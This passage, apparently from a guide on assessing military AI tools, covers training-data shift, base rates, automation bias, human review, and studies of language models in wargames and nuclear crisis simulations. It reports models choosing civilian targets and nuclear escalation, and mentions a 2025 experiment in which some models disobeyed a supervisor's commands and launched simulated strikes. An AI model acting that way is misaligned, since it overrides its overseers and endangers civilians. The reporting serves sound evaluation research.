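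*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled measurement. The researchers, working mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector draws its box in the right place and names the right type of vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (which is meant to hide them from several kinds of sensor).

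Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which a person could plainly see the vehicle, so the hard part was telling one type from another. A drone looking at a distant treeline would also have to find the vehicle. The camouflaged test set contained only 303 images from the web, and the team tried only one detector, so the 30-point drop is not a general rule about camouflage. But it does show how much a score can fall when only the vehicles' covering changes.

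Shifts can also change which tool is best. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 detector configurations on their corrected landmine images. The familiar scenes came from Italy and the unfamiliar ones from the United States, with different slopes, camera angles and distances. The best score was 0.908 out of 1 on familiar scenes and 0.799 on unfamiliar ones. Different detectors achieved these two scores, so the gap doesn't show how much any one detector's score fell, and a buyer who chose the best detector on the Italian images would have missed the best one for the American images. The best detector on the American images still found only about two-thirds of the mines in them.

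How a supplier separates test data from training data can affect test results as much as the tool itself does. Lekhak and colleagues cite work by Baur and colleagues, whose mine detector was 99.3 per cent accurate on a test set only partly separate from the training data, and 71.5 per cent accurate on a completely separate one. Frames from a single drone flight look much alike, so if a supplier shuffles them and splits them between the training and test sets, the test will partly measure how well the model memorised that flight. An assessor should ask for results from flights, places and dates that were not in the training data.

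### Old data and an enemy who adapts

The ICRC warns that training data can rapidly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps changing its methods to surprise the other. The data may then no longer represent the conditions in which the tool is used, and the model may need a new evaluation or retraining. This suggests that a tool built on pre-war data will be least reliable soon after the fighting starts, which is probably when commanders will most want to use it.

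In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The developers could have predicted snow and collected winter images in advance. But tanks lose their turrets in combat, so a peacetime dataset would have contained few or no examples. An assessor can demand data that cover foreseeable changes, but for unforeseeable ones can only ask how quickly the supplier would notice and correct a new failure.

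Manson uses the term "algorithmic drift" for the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. The name is slightly misleading, because the software can stay the same while the world changes. Once a tool is in use, people can detect drift by counting analysts' corrections and watching for a slow rise. Before adoption, the supplier can check for it by training the model on data up to a certain date and testing it on later data.

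Retraining requires new labelled examples and the communications and computing power to use them. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* finds that distribution shift significantly limits AI in detecting network intrusions and malware. Its advice is mainly for large organisations, such as headquarters, that can update their systems regularly. A forward unit with an intermittent connection may have to keep using an outdated model.

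An enemy can also falsify the data, either by deceiving the sensors with decoys such as a fake tank or by gaining access to the training data and adding false images or changing labels. The tool flags a successful decoy just as it would a real target, so people need evidence from outside the tool to detect it. A thermal camera may show that the "tank" is cold, or repeated strikes on a supposed artillery battery may not reduce the shelling.

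For each important source, the assessor should find out who outside the organisation can alter it. Anyone can post on social media, for instance, while falsifying an army's own maintenance records would take a breach or an insider. A tool can still use social media as a source, but one that relies on it alone would be easy to fool.

### Few examples, and simulated ones

Even an enormous database may contain very few examples of the outcome the tool has to predict. Probasco and colleagues give the example of uprisings. Analysts may have a vast supply of social media posts and news reports, but there have been hundreds of uprisings at most, far fewer than the number of recorded weather events. Armed forces face a similar shortage of examples when an adversary hides its most valuable equipment. An assessor using Goldfarb and Lindsay's table to judge whether data are plentiful should therefore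 count examples of the outcome, whatever the size of the database.

A perfect score means little when the test set is small. Suppose a tool detects all ten missile launchers in its test set. If its true detection rate were only 74 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all ten (0.74 to the power of ten). The test therefore gives reasonable grounds for believing that the rate is above 74 per cent, but doesn't show that it is close to 100.

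Newer models have reduced part of this problem. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Stein and colleagues reached their score of 86.6 with 24 photographs of each vehicle type, because they started from a detector that had already learned from large general collections. But the same detector did badly on camouflaged vehicles, because the military training set contained none and the general training didn't make up for that.

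Sometimes better data retention would help. When the Maven team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it discovered that the American navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. Vasankari (2026) argues more broadly in *War Machine Learning* that the data ecosystem is both the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity for improving it.

Developers can fill some gaps with simulated data. Probasco and colleagues say the simulation must represent reality accurately, which is easier to check for missiles and ships than for political behaviour. A simulation of how a crowd will react to a curfew contains its designers' assumptions about crowds. A model trained on it will reproduce those assumptions, and testing the model on more crowds from the same simulation will seem to confirm them.

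Stein and colleagues measured how much the quality of simulation matters. They used two image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, making a quarter of the training mix synthetic. With the better model, the overall score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little less than half of the original loss. Simply drawing black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from teaching the detector to cope with partly hidden vehicles.

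The results for multi-spectral camouflage were worse. The editing models had probably been trained on few examples of it and drew it poorly. Training on images from the weaker model lowered the average score on this type from 75.4 to 66.5, so poor synthetic images appear to have been worse than none, although the results varied a good deal between runs. Adapting the better model with 14 pairs of images based on real photographs of multi-spectral camouflage helped to make its images useful, and the score rose to 76.5. With a larger share of synthetic images, it rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell.

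Scores on vehicles without camouflage stayed between 85.6 and 87.7 throughout. A supplier who tested only on those vehicles would have seen almost no difference between detectors whose scores on camouflaged vehicles differed by as much as 13 points.

Simulation can also help with testing. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, with a baseline detector for each, so researchers can measure how models perform outside their training conditions. Simulated tests are a cheap way to find weaknesses before a tool is used, but passing them is limited evidence that the tool will work in practice. The ICRC recommends that developers tell users when a system has been tested only in simulation.

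### How many of the flags will be right

If a tool looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even when its data are accurate and its detection rate is good.

Suppose a tool examines *N* objects, of which a share *p* are real targets. This share is called the base rate. The tool flags a share *s* of the targets, its detection rate, and a share *f* of everything else, its false-alarm rate. It therefore produces *s* × *p* × *N* correct flags and *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N* false ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all flags that are correct. Dividing the correct flags by the total makes *N* cancel out:

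PPV = *s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. In each row the tool examines 1,000 objects.

| Conditions | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 targets, *s* = 90%, *f* = 5% | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | about 82% |
| 10 targets, *s* = 90%, *f* = 5% | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 15% |
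| 10 targets after a shift, *s* = 70%, *f* = 10% | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | about 7% |

The tool is equally accurate in the first two rows, but targets are rarer in the second, so the false alarms come from a much larger group of other objects. In the third row, unfamiliar conditions also reduce the tool's accuracy, and about fourteen out of fifteen flags are wrong. A supplier who tested the original tool on equal numbers of targets and other objects could truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags were right, but it would be a serious mistake to apply that figure to a valley where one object in a hundred is a target.

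Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on how the flag is used. In the earlier example, an officer who considered a mistaken strike three times as bad as a successful one was good needed a probability above 75 per cent to justify a strike. A flag in the first row would clear that threshold, and one in the second row would fall far short. But the second tool could still save an analyst a lot of time. At two minutes per object, checking all 1,000 would take about 33 hours, while checking only the 59 or so flagged objects would take about two hours and cover nine of the ten targets. That use is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that flagged objects are targets or that unflagged ones are harmless.

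Raising the PPV to 90 per cent at a base rate of one in a hundred would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand, if the detection rate stayed at 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate was below one in a thousand, an assessor would have to test the tool on about 3,000 representative non-targets without a single false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to an area of ground, where nobody knows how many objects the software has considered. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Over 100 square kilometres, that would be 1,000 false detections. To take an invented example, if the area contained 50 enemy vehicles and the software found 45 of them, only about 4 per cent of its detections would be right. Software with an error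 rate that sounds tolerable for one square kilometre may therefore be useless for searching a whole district.

Decoys lower the PPV further. Suppose 1,000 objects include 200 real enemy vehicles and 200 decoys that trigger the tool just as often as the vehicles do. The tool flags 180 vehicles, 180 decoys and 30 of the other 600 objects, so the PPV is 46 per cent, down from 82 per cent without decoys. A false-alarm rate that the supplier measured without decoys would not reveal this drop. The base rate can be much lower than in these examples, and for warnings of nuclear attack it is close to zero.

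### What should count as passing

The ICRC recommends that data for these systems be reliable, validated and representative of the setting, including its civilians: where they are, how they move and what infrastructure they depend on. It also wants developers to test the systems against an adversary's likely deceptions. These are useful requirements, but they don't include numbers, so the assessor has to decide what would satisfy them. For a tool that flags objects or events, it would be reasonable to ask for:

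- **A record of each important source**, with its dates, its gaps and the people who labelled it, and the results of a second person's check on a random sample of the labels.
- **Test results from places and dates outside the training data**, separately for each condition in the use case. A single average could hide a complete failure in snow.
- **The number of cases behind each percentage**, especially for rare targets and for civilian objects that resemble them.
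- **A low and a high estimate of the base rate**, with the PPV for each, so that users can compare both with the probability they need before acting.
- **A way to measure errors in service**, in which people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged objects against another source. The plan should state how many errors would suspend the use.

The last item matters because analysts usually look only at what a tool has flagged, so they may discover its false alarms but not the targets it missed. Statistical estimates of the kind proposed for radar could give an earlier warning, though analysts would need to check them periodically against real answers.

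The assessor can approve a tool for only the terrain and season that its data cover, as with the brigade's vehicle finder. It would be much harder to find suitable limits for a tool that forecasts uprisings from social media, because it has few past cases to draw on and most of its inputs come from people with their own reasons for posting. The ICRC also wants developers to retest a system whenever its intended use changes or its results in the field fall short of expectations.

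### Human analysts have the same poor data

Someone might object that these requirements hold software to a higher standard than human analysts, who also work with missing reports, old photographs and enemy decoys but aren't asked for a false-alarm rate before they start. Commanders also have to act on incomplete information. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule associated with the American general Colin Powell, which was to decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because waiting for more usually meant deciding too late.

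There is a good case for using AI to help analysts review imagery. Maven was not used in the drone strike that killed ten civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on delays in bringing AI to drone video, although nobody can know whether the software would have prevented them. Another planned strike provides better evidence. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, but when the team later ran Maven on the same footage, it detected him in less than a second. Analysts also get tired and miss things, and there are far more images than they could ever review. One satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

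Yet people can often do more with the same data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These are overall figures, and the result could easily differ for another task or a newer model. Still, an analyst who has never seen a tank without a turret can usually recognise one from its tracks, its hull and the fact that a battle took place there the day before. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI for rare events, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of each case.

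If ten headquarters use the same model and it fails in snow, all ten may overlook the same column of vehicles. Ten analysts are less likely to make the same mistake at once, though shared training or a shared assumption about the enemy can lead them to it. Georgetown's CSET says in a policy brief that commanders who use AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield take on a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail and with what consequences.

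Poor data alone should not disqualify a tool, but the checks are still necessary because the tool's advantage over analysts may disappear in conditions missing from its training data. Any comparison between the tool and the analysts has to give both the same images and time limit, cover the full range of conditions in the use case, and count the analysts' errors as well as the tool's.

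## Testing the tool alone and with the people who will use it

A tool can classify images more accurately than analysts and still make the analysts' decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of analysts has to sort 200 vehicles into military and civilian. Working separately, the analysts get 160 right and the tool gets 170 right. When the analysts see the tool's answers, they accept 150 of its 170 correct ones and overrule the other 20. They correct 9 of its 30 mistakes and accept the other 21. Together they get 159 right (150 + 9), one fewer than the analysts got without the tool.

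Testing only the tool or only the officers would have missed this. An assessor needs to know both how good the outputs are and what people decide after seeing them. If the outputs are bad, the supplier has to improve them. If they are good but officers ignore them, training or a different display is more likely to help.

### Language models as military advisers

Testers can check the outputs of a tool that finds vehicles largely by using labelled images from unfamiliar places and dates. A language model that drafts courses of action is harder to test, because there is no set of correct plans to compare its drafts with. Armed forces are buying such tools anyway. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for them, including Thunderforge, a project in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building software to draft operational plans and wargame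 them automatically.

Researchers have mostly studied these models by putting them in simulated conflicts and recording what they choose. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on the methods, usually without the human comparison.

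Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to find out which targets models would choose to bomb. In each run, one model plays six invented countries through 14 turns of a crisis fought mainly in the air. On each turn, the model chooses up to three actions for each country from a list of 30. Fifteen of these are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played 30 runs, ten in each of three regions.

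| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The first row matters most to a legal adviser because international humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects, whereas a strike on a bridge may be lawful. Llama 3.1 did clearly worse on that row than the other two models. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be chance, and so could the differences in dual-use strikes. The region had little effect on how often the models chose civilian targets.

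Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks. These figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one or two questions would have missed that increase.

Six countries choosing up to three actions over 14 turns make at most 252 choices in a run, so even Llama 3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes could be as little as 1.4 per cent of its choices. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no human players were given the same list for comparison. Still, a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital in one exercise out of six would soon be removed. Even a low rate in an artificial test is a reason to investigate outputs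 that should never occur.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The most widely reported recent simulation is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which was more extreme.

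At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Nuclear escalation was a weak deterrent, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the moves at the nuclear level.

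The effect of deadlines is probably more useful than the headline figure to someone assessing a planning tool. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight games that had a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time in open-ended play, and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a supplier who demonstrated the model only in open-ended games could honestly have described it as restrained.

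Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, far less often than the 95 per cent figure might suggest. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases resulted from random accidents Payne had built into the game, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

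*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the game for tying aggression to winning and forcing jumps in escalation. The criticism has some merit. Payne reports that in the open-ended games the side more willing to escalate usually gained the advantage, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. But the rules don't fully explain the escalation, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and held back until it faced a deadline.

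Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" systems. In another game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The work of Rivera and colleagues and of Payne had led them to expect escalation, but the two countries at first avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. This surprised League and Dawson enough that they raised the stakes. Their article's subtitle, "We Don't Know. We Should Find Out," fairly describes the current state of the research.

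The rate of escalation depends on the game as well as the model, so nobody should apply Payne's 95 per cent to a tool in a headquarters. Comparisons within one game are more informative. If the same model behaves differently after the tester adds a deadline, an assessor knows to check whether deadlines also change the behaviour of the headquarters tool, even though the size of any effect there will be different.

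### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, tried to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of prompt wording. Scale AI's commercial interest is a possible source of bias, though the results do little to promote the models. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

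In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, where the models played the leaders themselves over many turns.

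The answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied widely by country. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea and about 10 per cent of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

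Because of this instability, a few test runs can easily miss bad advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and one who asks ten times still has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of ten). If the output occurs once in a hundred runs, a tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A supplier's demonstration of a few well-chosen examples therefore provides almost no evidence about rare bad advice.

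Part of the variation comes from a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. A supplier could turn this setting down so that the tool nearly always gave the same answer, but that answer would still be only one of several that the model might have given. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

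Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which one country has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate, and launching guarantees victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. When the nuclear-armed country was already winning comfortably and did not need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of the English runs, 13 per cent of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

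Touchent then kept the English prompt but added an instruction to write out all the analysis in English. Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Somebody who wanted a record of the reasoning could easily add such an instruction to a fielded tool without anyone suspecting that it might affect the recommendation.

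The game is strange, and Touchent presented it as a board game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what these models would advise a government. But they suggest that testing a tool in English isn't enough if a French-speaking headquarters will use it, and that the tool should be tested again whenever its standing instructions change.

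### From a simulation to a tool in service

Most published studies use off-the-shelf models. A fielded tool will have its own instructions, documents and software around the model, and perhaps further training. Jensen and colleagues want each such system to have its own independent evaluation. Drinkall thinks some of the tendencies could plausibly survive retraining, because it is hard to remove associations that a model has already learned. That is a reason to test the finished tool for the same failures, though it may not have them.

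Multiple-choice tests also leave out answers that a staff would want. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses and in 14 of 24 arms-control responses. In each of those 14, they proposed some form of conditional cooperation. A model that looks uncooperative when it has to answer yes or no might therefore draft a sensible compromise when it can write its own answer.

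The simulation is weaker still if software also plays the enemy. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame report from George Mason University, warns that AI can make states behave too rationally and underrepresent their leaders' psychology and domestic politics. A plan that repeatedly beats such an opponent may still fail against a frightened general.

An assessor testing a planning tool can still borrow a good deal from this research. It makes sense to test the finished system in the users' own language, run each scenario many times, and compare versions with and without a deadline. Long exercises are better than single questions because Drinkall found that harm increased in later turns. Human staff should also work through the same scenarios, because a finding such as "the model proposed an unlawful target in 3 per cent of plans" is hard to judge without knowing how often the staff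 do the same.

If a tool can act as well as advise, an assessor should also find out which messages it can send and which other systems it can operate, because human decision-making is no safeguard against steps the software can take on its own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

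### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Even a tool with good outputs can mislead its users. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

Wrongly rejecting a tool's output can kill people, as can wrongly accepting it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A policy of always overruling the machine when in doubt would therefore not be safe.

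Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies among future officers. In an online experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten trials with a limit of ten or seven seconds each. In most trials they gave an answer, received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

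Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Like the cadets, the 702 were all 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the comparison group, at 44.4 per cent against 45.1 per cent.

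The 3.9 per cent makes the cadets look safer than they were, because it is a share of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The difference between the groups is still substantial, but a commander who planned around 3.9 per cent would expect only about half as many errors as the cadets made.

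The figures for aversion are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep their answer because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the software. The claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias needs better evidence.

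### What experience and training change

Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting the cadets' better results to their training, but say that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has less reason to stick to an answer. But the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, and none of those factors predicted the bias. Something else about the cadets mattered, which could have been their military training, the way the academy selects them, or how seriously they took the exercise. The two surveys were also three years apart.

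The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the source of the advice was labelled "extensively tested" and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the labels were honest, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. An exaggerated test record will most mislead people who have learned to rely on such records, so training users well makes honest testing of the tool more important.

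Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment gives some reason to be careful with short courses. Automation bias in their full sample followed a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be the most overconfident. If the same holds for officers, an afternoon's introduction to AI could make them trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. A better course would let them work with the actual tool and see it fail. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective measures against automation bias get people to question outputs and verify them independently. Explanations of the tool's reasoning can increase the bias if they are too simple or too demanding.

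Improving the tool may make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct marks in a row has little reason to examine the next one. A more accurate tool could still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall because it makes fewer errors, but the assessor can't assume that analysts will catch the same share of those errors as before.

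The aircraft experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, since participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. This kind of error matters a great deal in practice. Someone using the brigade's vehicle finder, for example, would make it by overlooking a tank that the software had not marked.

A local trial can cover these gaps at reasonable cost. The intended users work through one set of cases with the tool and a comparable set without it, under the time limits in the written use case and for the length of a normal shift. The cases must include some in which the tool is wrong and some in which it misses something. The assessor then counts four outcomes: correct advice that the users accepted, correct advice that they rejected, wrong advice that they followed and wrong advice that they caught. If the users do no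 better with the tool than without it and save no useful amount of time, the tool has failed the trial, no matter how well it did alone.

### Whether a human reviewer can rescue a weak tool

Suppliers and officials often answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by saying that a human makes the final decision. This is a good answer for some uses, as with the tool whose flags were right only 15 per cent of the time but were quick for an analyst to check. For other uses, it is a good answer only if the reviewer catches enough of the tool's errors.

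In the invented example of the targeting cell, a new tool raised the daily proposals from nine valid targets and one mistaken one to 70 valid and 30 mistaken. Suppose a reviewer checks the tool's proposals and never rejects a valid one. If a mistaken strike is three times as bad as a valid one is good, the reviewer has to catch at least 9 of the 30 mistakes for the cell to do as well as it did before. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the reviewer has to catch at least 23. The statement that a human decides would be true even if the reviewer caught none.

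The reviewer needs enough time to check each proposal. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to compare a proposal with other intelligence and look for civilians nearby. A hundred proposals a day would then take 25 hours to check, or more than two twelve-hour shifts. If the headquarters has only one reviewer, it can reduce the number of proposals, add staff or accept that most approvals will not involve that check. A plan for using the tool should state which option the headquarters has chosen, because if nobody decides, most proposals will be approved without the check.

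More time does not help much if the reviewer has only the information the tool used. Suppose 20 of the 30 mistakes are decoys that look exactly like real vehicles in the drone image. A reviewer with only that image can catch at most ten mistakes, however long they study it. Catching ten would be enough for the officer who weighs mistakes at three to one, but far too few for the one who weighs them at nine to one. To catch the decoys, the reviewer would need a source that the tool has not used.

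In some of the harder trials of the aircraft experiment, the researchers hid one of the three identifying features, so participants could not verify the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left the harder trials out of their analysis of automation bias, since nobody can be faulted for ignoring evidence they don't have. But a headquarters still has to decide such cases, and a reviewer who approves the AI's advice in one is only expressing trust in the tool.

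Whether people form their own view before seeing the AI's advice may also matter. Participants in the experiment gave their own answer first. An officer who opens a file marked "probable rocket launcher" has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment may understate automation bias in practice. Asking reviewers to record their own view of an image before they see the AI's label would be an easy precaution, at least for a sample of images.

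Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. The procedure favours approval if an officer has to justify every rejection in writing but can approve with one click, or if superiors count approved targets as output and rejections as delay. A reviewer should be able to reject or postpone a proposal without permission, and by default a proposal that is not reviewed in time should not go forward. Some valid targets will escape as a result. In a few settings, such as defence against incoming missiles, waiting may be more dangerous than acting, and there an assessor should admit that human review is a weak safeguard.

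Even a reviewer with all of these advantages will find some outputs much easier to check than others. An analyst can confirm a vehicle's type from a second photograph faster than they could search the whole valley for the vehicle. Checking a proposed course of action doesn't save time in the same way, because judging whether it is better than the alternatives means working through them, which is the job the tool was supposed to save. Human review is therefore more likely to make up for a weak classifier than for a weak planner.

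### Signs of rubber-stamping in the records

A headquarters can learn much about its reviews from ordinary computer logs if it sets them up before the tool goes into use. The most obvious figure is the time between opening a proposal and approving it. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, but outsiders have little way to settle the question without such records.

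The assessor should compare review times with what the procedure requires. If opening and reading the second source takes at least a minute, an approval after 20 seconds cannot have included it. The log can also record whether the reviewer opened that source. No single number of seconds separates a real review from a nominal one, because an empty field takes less time to check than an apartment block. The assessor should also look at the full distribution of times, especially at the end of long shifts, because a few long reviews can raise the average and obscure many short ones.

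The rejection rate is the other useful figure, but it means little without an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If 30 proposals in a hundred are mistaken, a reviewer who catches half of them will reject about 15. If the log has only one rejection in a hundred, nearly all the mistakes went through. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches four out of five mistakes will reject about four proposals in a hundred, and has only about a 2 per cent chance of rejecting none in a hundred (0.96 to the power of 100). A rejection rate near zero is reassuring only if evidence from outside the review shows that the tool is almost never wrong.

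Managers could raise the rate by telling reviewers to reject more proposals, but the reviewers might then reject good ones to meet the target. Someone else should therefore recheck a random sample of both approvals and rejections, using information the first reviewer did not have.

During exercises, the staff can also add proposals they know are wrong to the others and count how many the reviewer catches. Twenty such proposals are enough for a rough answer. As with the ten missile launchers in the earlier example, a perfect score sets only a lower limit, and a reviewer who catches all 20 probably has a true catch rate above 86 per cent. Reviewers are likely to be more alert when they know they are being tested, so the assessor should compare how long they take on proposals in the exercise and in operations. If they take four minutes on each in the exercise and 40 seconds in operations, the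 exercise score is very weak evidence of how well they review real proposals.

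## Deciding to adopt, restrict or refuse, and reviewing the decision

The trials give an assessor counts of a tool's errors. Any tool will make some, as will the staff who do the job now, so the standard is existing practice rather than perfection. A tool that wrongly flags 35 objects in a thousand could be a bad choice or an excellent one, depending on how well people do the work today.

### Comparing the tool with existing practice

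In this illustrative trial, a tenth of the objects are military targets.

| | Wrong flags | Missed targets | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, 1,000 objects | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Staff with the tool, 1,000 objects | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| Staff with the tool, 5,000 objects | 175 | 50 | 450 |

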